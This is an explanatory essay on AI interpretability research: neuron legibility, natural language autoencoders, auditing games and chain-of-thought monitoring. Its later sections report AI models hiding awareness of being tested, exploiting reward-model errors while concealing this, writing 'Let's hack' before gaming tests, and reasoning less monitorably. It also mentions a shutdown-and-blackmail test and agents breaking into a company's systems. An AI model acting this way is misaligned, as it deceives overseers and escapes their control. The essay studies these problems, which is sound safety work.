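In 2019 the safety researcher Evan Hubinger wrote up a conjecture by Chris Olah, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability. Olah expected models to become harder to understand, then easier, then harder again as they become more capable. Very simple models are easy to follow. Somewhat stronger ones are confusing because they can't yet form clear concepts and use muddled ones instead. Still stronger models should arrive at the clear concepts that people use, since those are good for describing the world. Beyond that, models may form better concepts for which people have no words. If Olah is right, a trend measured over one range of capability is weak evidence of what will happen in the next.

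Early tests did not find that larger models are easier to interpret. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a description of what makes a neuron fire, then predict the neuron's activations from that description alone. The predictions were worse for larger models. In the same year, Roland Zimmermann and colleagues showed people images that strongly activated a unit in a vision model and images that barely did, then asked which of two new images would activate it. Across nine models, they found that neither model size nor the amount of training data had an effect on how well people did. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, a network from 2014.

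Nick Cammarata's much more optimistic account begins with GoogLeNet (also known as InceptionV1). Cammarata worked on single neurons at OpenAI, helped write the Bills study, and now works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools. Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons are legible as they are, in models of up to trillions of parameters. On this view, researchers don't need a sparse autoencoder to untangle the network first.

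Much of the case comes from re-examining the examples that made people believe in tangled networks. One famous neuron in InceptionV1 responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that both share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In another example, a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. In 2019, Cammarata and Olah interpreted this as superposition, a way of storing the car feature for later neurons to recover. Cammarata has since found that no later neuron uses that combination of neurons.

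The last layer of InceptionV1 had almost no neurons that people could easily interpret. Cammarata attributes this to the network's design, and retrained it at the same size and on the same data with ordinary improvements from later years. Between 99% and 100% of the layer's neurons were then easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were all broadly legible, though a small one might have a single neuron for cars where a large one has neurons for many kinds of car. This is the essay's most direct evidence on size, and it contradicts the idea that a network packs unrelated things together when it is short of room. However, it covers only one family of vision models, and the newer designs that Zimmermann and colleagues tested were no easier for people to read than older ones.

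For language models, the essay offers a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each direction separately, as a *pole*. Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Many apparent oddities come from what the essay calls *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron's job extends to related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

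In 2023, by contrast, Cammarata's project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure, and Bricken and colleagues gave the median neuron in their small model 0 points out of 14. The essay attributes the difference to better tools and more modern models. If the tools explain much of it, the decline that Bills and colleagues found may have come partly from weak explanations rather than from large models. But the new standard is also different, because someone looking for a neuron's main job can give most weight to its strong activations. Weak activations are often only loosely related to that job. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. As Cammarata acknowledges, the share of neurons with one job depends on how weak an activation the auditor still counts.

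Goodfire followed the essay with a more technical test. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Deleting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each pass raised the prediction loss by only 2.9%. Under the 2020 scaling law, that is like training with a little over half the compute, far better than the tenth for GPT-4's autoencoder. But the autoencoder had to rebuild the activations from features, whereas Tigges and colleagues left the strong activations unchanged. Their result shows how few neurons somebody would have to explain for each token, but it doesn't show that anybody has explained them.

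They tested the explanations separately. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a second model used it to judge whether the neuron would fire on a passage. The second model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, a fairly easy comparison because random text seldom has anything to do with a given neuron. More impressively, when a neuron was switched off, activations predicted from its description repaired 73% of the damage that any such repair could fix, which a vague or wrong description would not do. The descriptions worked best where neurons fire strongly.

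Researchers outside Goodfire have found some support for the idea. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, from a project for Anthropic's fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but adds the word "John" in both cases. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. However, Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so a fact may still take a long time to trace even if each neuron involved is readable.

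The number of neurons is where size does seem to matter. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied Goodfire's deletion test to 23 open models and measured how many neurons each needed per token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

| Model family | Parameters | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
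|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

If 3% of these neurons remain unexplained, in line with Cammarata's audit of a different model, the smallest Gemma 3 model would use about 400 unexplained neurons for each token and the largest about 8,600. A larger model's answers may therefore be much harder to trace even if its individual neurons are no harder to read. Encouragingly, the number of neurons needed grows more slowly than the number of parameters in all four families, but it does not level off.

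inneratom-ai also found that in two mixture-of-experts models much of the apparent tidiness came from the way the model sorts tokens between experts, and has not yet checked this in the model that Goodfire used. Goodfire had left one part of that model, an expert that handles every token, out of the deletions. Counting it, the share of active neurons kept under Goodfire's rule rises from about 8% to about 18%.

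Other specialists were unenthusiastic about the essay. *Media Monitor* reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be true, because a person can know what most neurons respond to and hardly anything about how hundreds of thousands of them combine to produce an answer. Before Goodfire had published the technical results, Christopher Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, found the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture, and objected that it stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). Cammarata has said that some readers took the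 claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Goodfire sells tools for reading models, so it has a commercial interest in models being readable, though it would also have customers if they were tangled. Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, an interview with Goodfire's founder, Eric Ho, credits his team with disentangling superposition. Cammarata now considers superposition the wrong explanation for the cases that made it famous.

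### Whether to aim for the whole machine

Researchers also disagree about whether to try to explain whole models. In March 2025 Nanda's team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than *probes*, simple classifiers trained directly on activations, at detecting harmful requests, and it cut back its work on the autoencoders. By December 2025 Nanda had concluded that the field's most ambitious hopes were probably dead, and that month the team announced a wider turn to what it called "pragmatic" interpretability. It would pick problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, measure progress on tasks with a checkable result, and try the simplest method first, even if that meant just reading what a model had written.

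Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 illustrate the approach. Researchers compared the model's activations on prompts that looked like tests with those on ordinary prompts, and found directions that seemed to represent being tested. When they suppressed these directions, the model misbehaved somewhat more. They learned something important about the model without tracing a circuit or compiling a complete list of features.

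Leo Gao, who had led the GPT-4 autoencoder study, made the case for full reverse engineering in the same month. A method that only has to score well on a chosen task can succeed for reasons that stop holding when conditions change, and someone who knows the mechanism can better see what would break it. Gao pointed to recent progress with models trained to have few connections, which makes the models easier to take apart. Bushnaq and others have tried to split up a network's weights instead of its activations, since the weights carry out the computation. Potts, who later criticised Cammarata, shares the ambition of understanding models deeply and had defended it as realistic and useful in an August 2025 essay answering sceptics.

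Both sides can find support in Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), which tests neurons on safety problems. Neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, as a pragmatist would expect. But labelled examples exist only for problems someone has already thought of. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models when nobody had told the auditor what to look for. Most of the "unlearning" methods it tested, which are meant to remove hazardous knowledge, appeared only to hide it, so they could easily have passed a test of the model's answers.

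The case for full reverse engineering also depends on how much carries over from one model to the next. Cammarata reports similar results in Kimi K3, a far larger model than Qwen3-32B, which is somewhat encouraging. But that audit, like all the neuron studies described here, used an open model. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that outsiders don't know whether the methods apply to the leading companies' unpublished designs, but expects at least some of the work to transfer.

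## Using AI to explain AI

Goodfire's researchers had AI agents describe their model's neurons and a second model test the descriptions. The strongest argument that opacity is temporary relies on this kind of automation. A more capable model leaves more to explain, but if models do the explaining, it can also be a better explainer, so understanding can grow with capability.

In the boldest version of the argument, a model can explain any model as capable as itself. Understanding would then lag behind capability only by the time it takes to turn a finished model into its own explainer. In May 2026, Anthropic researchers published a method that does roughly this. The main stage of training took a day and a half on one open model. How much this shortens the lag depends on whether people can trust the explanations and whether AI speeds up explaining models more than it speeds up building them.

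### Turning activations into sentences

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces the *natural language autoencoder*, which uses three copies of the model that the researchers want to explain. The target copy stays unchanged and supplies activations. The *activation verbaliser* receives the activations for a single token and writes a few short paragraphs describing them. The *activation reconstructor* receives only this description and tries to recover the original activations. If it comes close, the description must have carried much of the information in them.

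Call the activations h, the description z and the reconstruction ĥ. The process runs

h → z → ĥ

and training makes this loss as small as possible:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The researchers score the reconstructions by the fraction of variance explained, as they do for sparse autoencoders. If the reconstructions are off by a squared distance of 0.15 on average, and always guessing the average activations would be off by 0.5, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

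The reconstructor learns in the usual way, by small changes to its weights that reduce the error. The verbaliser can't be trained this way, because it outputs words, and a word can't be adjusted by a small amount. It learns by trial and error instead. It writes several descriptions of the same activations, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

At the start, the verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received activations in place of a word. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which they told to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the point where a text breaks off. This gives a score of about 0.3 to 0.4, which the main training raises to between 0.6 and 0.8. The sparse autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet scored at least 0.65, so a few hundred words of English seem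 to carry about as much information as a list of features, though the scores come from different models and layers.

Each doubling of the number of training steps raises the score by about the same amount. If a doubling added 0.05, reaching 0.8 would take four times as much training as reaching 0.7, and reaching 0.9 would take sixteen times as much. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, raising the score from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips.

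A higher score doesn't have to mean a better explanation. The loss doesn't reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the two networks could develop a private code in which odd word choices encode the numbers. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled while the score rose. The finished versions don't seem to depend on such a code, since the score fell only slightly when the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think enough further training would probably produce one eventually, so people can't rely on more training alone to improve their understanding.

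On five tests with known answers, the descriptions became more informative during training, though sometimes only a little. In a classification test on Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy rose from 83% to 86%. The version for Opus 4.6 had a lower reconstruction score than the versions for two smaller models, yet it did best on four of the five tests. Differences between the models and their training budgets make this comparison hard to interpret, but it is another reason not to treat the score as a measure of understanding.

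### What the descriptions revealed about Claude Opus 4.6

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka", the most obvious hint in the message. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. In four more conversations, with replies in Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, the descriptions also kept mentioning the language of the coming reply and hardly ever any other.

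The model seemed to be treating users as foreign speakers on almost no evidence, so the researchers suspected the training data. Perhaps someone had translated the questions in some examples into English but left the answers in the original language. The researchers later found such examples. This finding shows where the behavior probably came from, which is often more useful to a developer than a circuit showing how the network computed a Russian reply, because the developer can correct the data.

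In another case, the researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result. The researchers checked this with circuit-tracing graphs, which showed features for "ends in 91" outweighing the one for "ends in 92". Circuit tracing is more useful when a quicker method suggests where to look.

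The audit also looked for signs that the model recognised safety tests without writing that it had. In one test, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down, and learns enough about the engineer's affair to attempt blackmail. In a run where it chose not to blackmail the engineer, its written reasoning expressed no suspicion, but one of the descriptions read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

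To measure this, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as test-aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that by this measure the model was aware of being tested in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding, though it never wrote that it was. The figure was 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, and under 1% for real conversations with users.

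The last figure matters because the rule is easy to trigger. If one description in 200 raised a false alarm, about 22% of transcripts would count as test-aware. The low rate in real conversations shows that false alarms are much rarer than that, at least in ordinary text. They could be more common on benchmark questions, which look like exam questions whether or not the model treats them as a test.

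Nobody can observe whether a model thinks it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their measure moved in the right direction. It rose when they pushed the model's activations towards those for being tested and fell when they pushed the other way. When they rewrote prompts from eleven tests to look more realistic, it fell or stayed the same on all eleven. This is good evidence that the method detects something related to test awareness, but not that the 26% figure is accurate. On the blackmail test, the method clearly missed cases, since it found less awareness than the model's own written reasoning contained. The model's suspicion was missing even from the descriptions for words right next to where it was written.

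### How far to trust a description

The descriptions regularly include things that aren't true. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Claims about the general theme are more reliable than claims about details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs over several neighbouring tokens. But the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. False claims about what the model was computing are much harder to catch than false claims about a text, which anyone can check against the text itself.

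One way to test such a claim is to edit it. The researchers returned to the couplet about grabbing a carrot, which Opus 4.6, like an earlier Claude model, ends with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activations. About half the time, the model ended the line with one of the new rhymes, though some of the lines were odd. When they instead replaced the activations with the edited reconstruction, the model's behaviour didn't change.

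A further experiment makes it less likely that such edits just push the model towards a particular word. The user asked for an odd number, but a line in the model's instructions implied that even numbers would earn a reward. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions made it much more likely to give an odd one, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

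The computation required is a more practical limit. The verbaliser generates about 500 tokens for each token it describes, so a transcript of 10,000 tokens produces around five million tokens of description. The researchers consider it impractical to cover every token in transcripts longer than roughly 10,000 tokens. For an agent that works all day, they would have to choose excerpts and could miss important moments.

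### Looking for a motive that researchers planted

In an *auditing game*, researchers train a model to have a hidden motive and challenge an auditor to find it. Because they planted the motive, they know the right answer. In the game Anthropic used, the model is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with dozens of strange habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. All of these habits exploit supposed errors in *reward models*, the networks that score a model's answers during training. The model learned about the errors from synthetic documents about a fictitious Oxford study, and further training taught it to exploit them and hide this. To win, an auditor must discover the motive that the habits share, not just the habits.

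The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. With natural language autoencoders and no access to the training data, it won 12% to 15% of the time. Without natural language autoencoders, it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the audited model to show one of its habits, then found descriptions that labelled the habit as a known reward-model bias. Sparse autoencoders had features for particular habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the motive that connected them.

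Human auditors have done better with more access. When Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced the game in March 2025, three teams of researchers who had the model's weights and training data found the motive, while a fourth team that could only talk to the model did not. Training data helped the AI agents too. An agent that could search the documents from the first stage of training did well without interpretability tools, and adding natural language autoencoders did not improve its results.

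The researchers also had help choosing where to train the autoencoder, because an earlier study had found a feature for reward-model bias just before the middle of the network. When they trained one two-thirds of the way through, its descriptions mentioned particular biases but not the reward model. An auditor with an unfamiliar model would have no earlier finding to guide that choice.

A low success rate is less of a problem for an AI auditor, because it can try many times. If each attempt had an independent 12% chance of success, ten attempts would have a 72% chance of producing at least one success. With a 15% chance per attempt, that rises to 80%. But attempts by the same agent are not really independent, and someone would still have to pick out the correct report from the eight or nine wrong ones.

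### Oracles and automated investigators

An *activation oracle* is a model that answers questions about activations, such as "What language is this text in?" Researchers train it on cases where they already know the answer, often because they wrote the instruction that the activations reflect. An oracle is convenient for someone who knows what to ask, but the researchers who investigated the Russian replies didn't know what to ask, and they say it is hard to imagine a question that would have led them to the same observation.

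Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also turned their verbalisers into oracles. These did better than an oracle made directly from Opus 4.6, but longer training as a verbaliser didn't consistently help. A simpler preparation that takes less compute, in which the model learns to reproduce the words that came just before an activation, often worked equally well. Scores shifted by as much as 10% in either direction when the researchers reworded a question. The oracles also confidently invented answers. In one case about bypassing electronic locks, an oracle made up a reason involving memorable brand names. Such inventions are harder to spot than a verbaliser's, because the question gives the oracle material for a plausible answer.

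Automated investigators go further and run a series of steps, writing descriptions of features and then testing them, as Goodfire's models did. In the standard process that Barez and colleagues describe, a feature gets a new description if the current one predicts its activity poorly. By 2026, such systems could also propose what a whole circuit does, while earlier ones had only found its parts.

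Like people, these agents have too much detail to sort through. Even a short conversation can produce thousands of active features, many of them about punctuation or grammar. One remedy in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results, is to average the activations over a whole message before breaking them into features. A message of 1,000 tokens then yields one list of features instead of 1,000. In a test on a model's wrong answer to a number puzzle, the features from individual tokens mostly concerned digits and arithmetic, while the top averaged feature concerned wrong answers to such puzzles.

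The shorter lists of averaged features lose some detail. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, picked the right message out of ten 74% of the time when given the averaged features and 95% when given the ordinary ones. But it preferred the averaged features as a complete description of a message 77% of the time. The loss of detail could be worth accepting for an auditor deciding which conversations to read closely.

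### Whether explaining or building gains more

The models that help explain AI systems also help build them. Using ratings from its own models, Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models design experiments and draw the right conclusions from them, which is an important part of such work. It compared 20 models with human experts on eight open-ended problems typical of leading AI research. A model gets a multiplier of two if it matches the best expert's score using half as much computing for its experiments. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025 (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0 months), compared with every 14 months before that. At the new rate, it would grow sixteenfold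 in a year, rather than less than twofold at the old rate.

Better experiments should help interpretability researchers too, but understanding needs the larger boost.

There is a decent case that AI will speed up interpretability more than it speeds up the development of new models. Researchers can test an explanation on a finished model, often through thousands of small experiments that agents can run in parallel. Training a new model, by contrast, takes an enormous amount of computing that agents cannot skip. Interpretability has also depended heavily on human labour, such as the hours it took to understand a single circuit-tracing graph, which AI labour can directly replace.

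How much this helps depends on the work that AI can't speed up. If it makes a share *p* of a job *s* times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Suppose that AI does half the work of building models ten times as fast, and 80% of the work of explaining them. These are made-up figures. Building becomes 1.8 times as fast and explaining 3.6 times. If understanding had been advancing at half the rate of capability, it would now almost keep up, at 98%. But suppose people still have to check the explanations themselves, and checking takes up 60% of the work. Explaining then becomes only 1.6 times as fast, and understanding drops to 43% of the rate of capability.

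Capability work has an advantage because its results are easier to check. An agent that tries to improve a model can run a benchmark and see whether the score went up. It can try again thousands of times, and developers can train it on the results. Explanations mostly have no answer key, except in artificial cases such as auditing games, where researchers planted the answer. There is also no agreed way to count explanations of a fixed quality, so interpretability has no doubling time to compare with TasteVal's three months. For now, AI probably gives the larger boost to capability. Easy and reliable ways to check explanations would do more to change that than using AI to write more of them.

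### Who checks the explainer

An AI used to explain other AI systems is a network that nobody can fully explain. A second model can check its work, but that model also needs checking, and so does every model added after it. The checks may not be independent either if the models come from the same company and learned from similar data.

The research on natural language autoencoders, for example, used Claude models both to produce results and to check them. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries that started the training, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the descriptions were true. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the auditing game, and Claude Opus 4.6 graded its reports. People also took part at several points. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions for test awareness and agreed with the automated grader on 97% of them, and they adjusted the instructions for grading audit reports until the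 results matched their judgement on 22 reports. Still, a blind spot shared by all the Claude models could have affected every stage. Anthropic has released its code and autoencoders for open models, so outsiders can repeat parts of the work with other judges.

A verbaliser may be more trustworthy than the model it describes. Training rewards it for descriptions that help to rebuild the model's activations, so it might describe the model honestly even if the model is dishonest. But it starts out as a copy of that model, and it may not be able to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a model with a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, may be unable to state the trigger even when other methods can detect it.

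Barez and colleagues rate automated interpretability and models' explanations of themselves low on robustness to deception, and full reverse engineering high. They also cite work in which models trained to disclose their hidden objectives did so with high accuracy. That is encouraging, but a model can only learn to disclose the kinds of objective its trainers thought to include.

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL expect AI to become harder to understand. Their June 2026 editorial in *Science* describes three trends behind this, which Liu (2026) summarises in *AI's Understanding of Humans Has Begun to Surpass Humans' Understanding of AI*, a Chinese news report. AI systems increasingly design and improve other AI systems, in ways that people find hard to follow. They also increasingly deal with one another in large groups, where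 their messages may drift away from human language. Finally, AI agents are learning a great deal about human behaviour, and may come to understand people better than people understand them. *Researchers warn advanced AI agents are quietly creating a knowledge gap* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Horvitz sees a "narrowing window to understand AI".

The editorial argues for these trends without measuring them, but the research on natural language autoencoders offers small examples of two. In the early runs that turned to garble, two networks exchanged messages that worked for them but meant nothing to people. AI also did much of the work of building and testing the explainer. The concern about agents that understand people also applies to explanations. Horvitz and West warn that AI's output may increasingly match what people expect instead of what is true. An explainer that had learned what researchers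 find convincing could satisfy them even when it was wrong.

Barez and colleagues similarly worry that automated reports can look rigorous and complete when they aren't, and that an explaining model can repeat the same mistake across every feature it studies. If developers then use the findings to improve the next explainer, errors can reinforce themselves while the scores keep rising. Their main proposal is that human experts review a random sample of the explanations, for instance 5%, without knowing which ones have already passed other checks.

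Checking 5% of the explanations for Claude 3 Sonnet's 34 million features would mean reviewing 1.7 million of them. At five minutes each, that is about 70 years of full-time work. People could estimate the overall error rate to within two percentage points from a random sample of 2,400, so measuring how good an explainer is on average takes far less work. But a sample can't be relied on to catch a rare mistake. If one explanation hides something dangerous, people who check 5% of them will still miss it 95% of the time.

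The other safeguards target such cases more directly. Barez and colleagues want auditors to generate explanations several times, look for contradictions, and test some of the explanations by altering the model. Auditors should also plant features designed to fool the explainer, and measure its accuracy on features that people already understand. Regulators should treat an automated finding as a hypothesis until it has passed such checks, and recheck it whenever developers change the model. This is sound advice, but rechecking findings means repeating much of the work with every release.

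The regress can stop when an explanation leads to something people can check. The Russian replies led to a set of badly translated examples, and anyone who could read both languages could see what was wrong. An explainer that reports nothing suspicious gives people nothing comparable to inspect. Barez and colleagues conclude that a model's own reports can't establish that it has no hidden objective, and automated audits are not yet much better. In the auditing game, where there was a hidden motive to find, the agent with the best new tool and no training data missed it at least 85% of the time.

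## Reasoning that models write down

Natural language autoencoders take a lot of extra computing to put a model's activations into words. Developers can read the reasoning that a model writes for itself as soon as the model runs, with no extra computing. If that text were a complete and accurate account of the computation, understanding would hardly lag behind capability.

Chains of thought have already helped people work out what AI agents did and why. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, helped investigate and said the investigators had relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought (Mowshowitz, *Astra is hard to monitor*, 2026).

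### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

Researchers introduced chain of thought to make models better at hard problems, and its readability was a lucky side effect of how transformers work. A transformer produces each token by passing information through a fixed number of layers, from first to last. A result computed in the last layer can get back to the first only as text, which the model reads when it produces the next token.

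Suppose a model has 60 layers, and each can complete one step of a calculation. If the calculation has 200 steps and each depends on the one before, the model needs at least four passes through its layers. It therefore has to write down an intermediate result at least three times.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) describe a model's written reasoning as working memory that transformers must use for sufficiently difficult tasks. They add that people can understand this text by default, because models learn to write from human language. Only the first claim follows from the architecture, since a model could in principle give ordinary words private meanings.

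The paper, by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other organisations, describes this readability as valuable but fragile. Models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test, and their reasoning has also revealed mistakes in the tests and the models' hidden goals. Developers usually reward reasoning models only for the final answer, so the reasoning can contain an intention that training would have discouraged in the answer.

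Models also write down their reasoning on tasks they could do without writing it down. Korbak and colleagues consider this a less reliable basis for monitoring, because a model could stop doing it and still complete the task. They also warn that some dangerous acts may require little reasoning, so a harmless-looking chain of thought is not strong evidence that a model is safe.

### Faithful reasoning and monitorable reasoning

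Reasoning text is *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its answer, but often it doesn't. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Claude Opus 4.6 made a similar omission when it recognized safety tests without writing that it had.

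However, a model can follow a simple hint without working anything out. In the same year, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that models struggled to evade monitors on tasks they could do only by writing out their reasoning. Unfaithful reasoning on easy questions is therefore weak evidence that models' reasoning on hard questions is also unfaithful.

*Monitorability* is how well a reader of a model's written reasoning can tell what the model is doing and why. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a December 2025 OpenAI paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues, argues that this matters more in practice than faithfulness. A chain of thought may omit most of the computation and still reveal that the model is cheating. Monitorability also depends on the reader, since a monitor that doesn't understand French can't use faithful reasoning written in French.

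### How OpenAI measures monitorability

Guan and colleagues built 13 evaluations, which run in 24 environments according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). In each, a second model acts as the monitor and tries to identify something about the first model's behaviour. The difficulty is knowing the right answer, and the three types of test get it in different ways:

- *Intervention* tests change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and measure how the model's answers change. The monitor has to recognise the hint's influence.
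- *Process* tests use problems with few possible solutions. One asks for the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, and experts listed three valid routes to the answer. If the model gets it right, the monitor should find one of those routes in its reasoning.
- *Outcome-property* tests use behaviour that researchers can identify from the result. If a model passes all the tests on an impossible coding task, it must have cheated, and the monitor should notice.

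The score multiplies two rates:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of other cases that it does not flag. A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 95% of honest work has a g-mean² of 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. Random guessing scores 0.25. Simple accuracy would be misleading. If a model cheats 1% of the time, a monitor that never flags anything is 99% accurate, but its g-mean² is zero.

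Intervention tests have to adjust for the chance that a model would have chosen the hinted answer anyway. Suppose it picks that answer 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint then accounts for at least 60 of those 85 points, or 71% of the matching answers, and a monitor that flags 71% of them gets a perfect score. But if the model follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses among four options, the hint accounts for 94% of the matching answers. The monitor would get a perfect score while missing a quarter of the answers the hint caused, so high scores on these tests can overstate how much a monitor detects.

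Most of the leading reasoning models that OpenAI tested in 2025 were fairly monitorable. Monitors that read only the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Monitors were weaker at detecting sycophancy, where a model shifts its judgement to please the user. All the monitors were OpenAI models, so they may have been better at following the reasoning of other OpenAI models.

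Guan and colleagues also tracked two large runs of *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training that rewards successful answers. Average monitorability rose early on and then stayed roughly level, apart from a considerable dip in the middle of one run. To study the effect of size, OpenAI trained a family of models whose initial training compute varied by a factor of 100. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could often match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. The smaller model takes more computing to run and may be slightly less capable, a drawback OpenAI calls a *monitorability tax*. OpenAI trained each size only once, and the medium-sized model didn't fit the trend.

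### The decline in 2026

In September 2026, less than a year after these fairly reassuring results, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra uses fewer tokens to reason, so its monitors have less to read. But shorter reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because Astra was also less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most output lengths. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that the new model is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

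Monitors that saw only Astra's actions did better than they had with earlier models. That helps stop harmful acts, but actions are often a poor guide to motives. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote that "our ability to rely on CoT [chain of thought] monitoring is progressively diminishing."

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reports in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than it had anticipated. One of these properties is models' need to write down their reasoning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that Astra, without writing down any working, solved maths problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes. Earlier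 models in the test had managed problems that would take those students about six minutes at most.

AISI's first estimate for Astra, in September, was about 30 minutes. The institute warned then that the figure might be too high because some of the problems could have been in the model's training data. Even a much smaller jump would be a large change for one generation of models.

### What makes the text less informative

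Korbak and colleagues predicted several ways that models' written reasoning could become unreadable. One is drift, because reinforcement learning on final answers rewards any text that leads to the right answer, whether or not people can follow it. Ordinary English is wordy, so a model under pressure to be brief might develop a more compact language. OpenAI's o3 already used words such as "disclaim" and "overshadow" in strange ways in its reasoning. Guan and colleagues point out that odd wording would lower their scores only if it concealed something the monitor needed.

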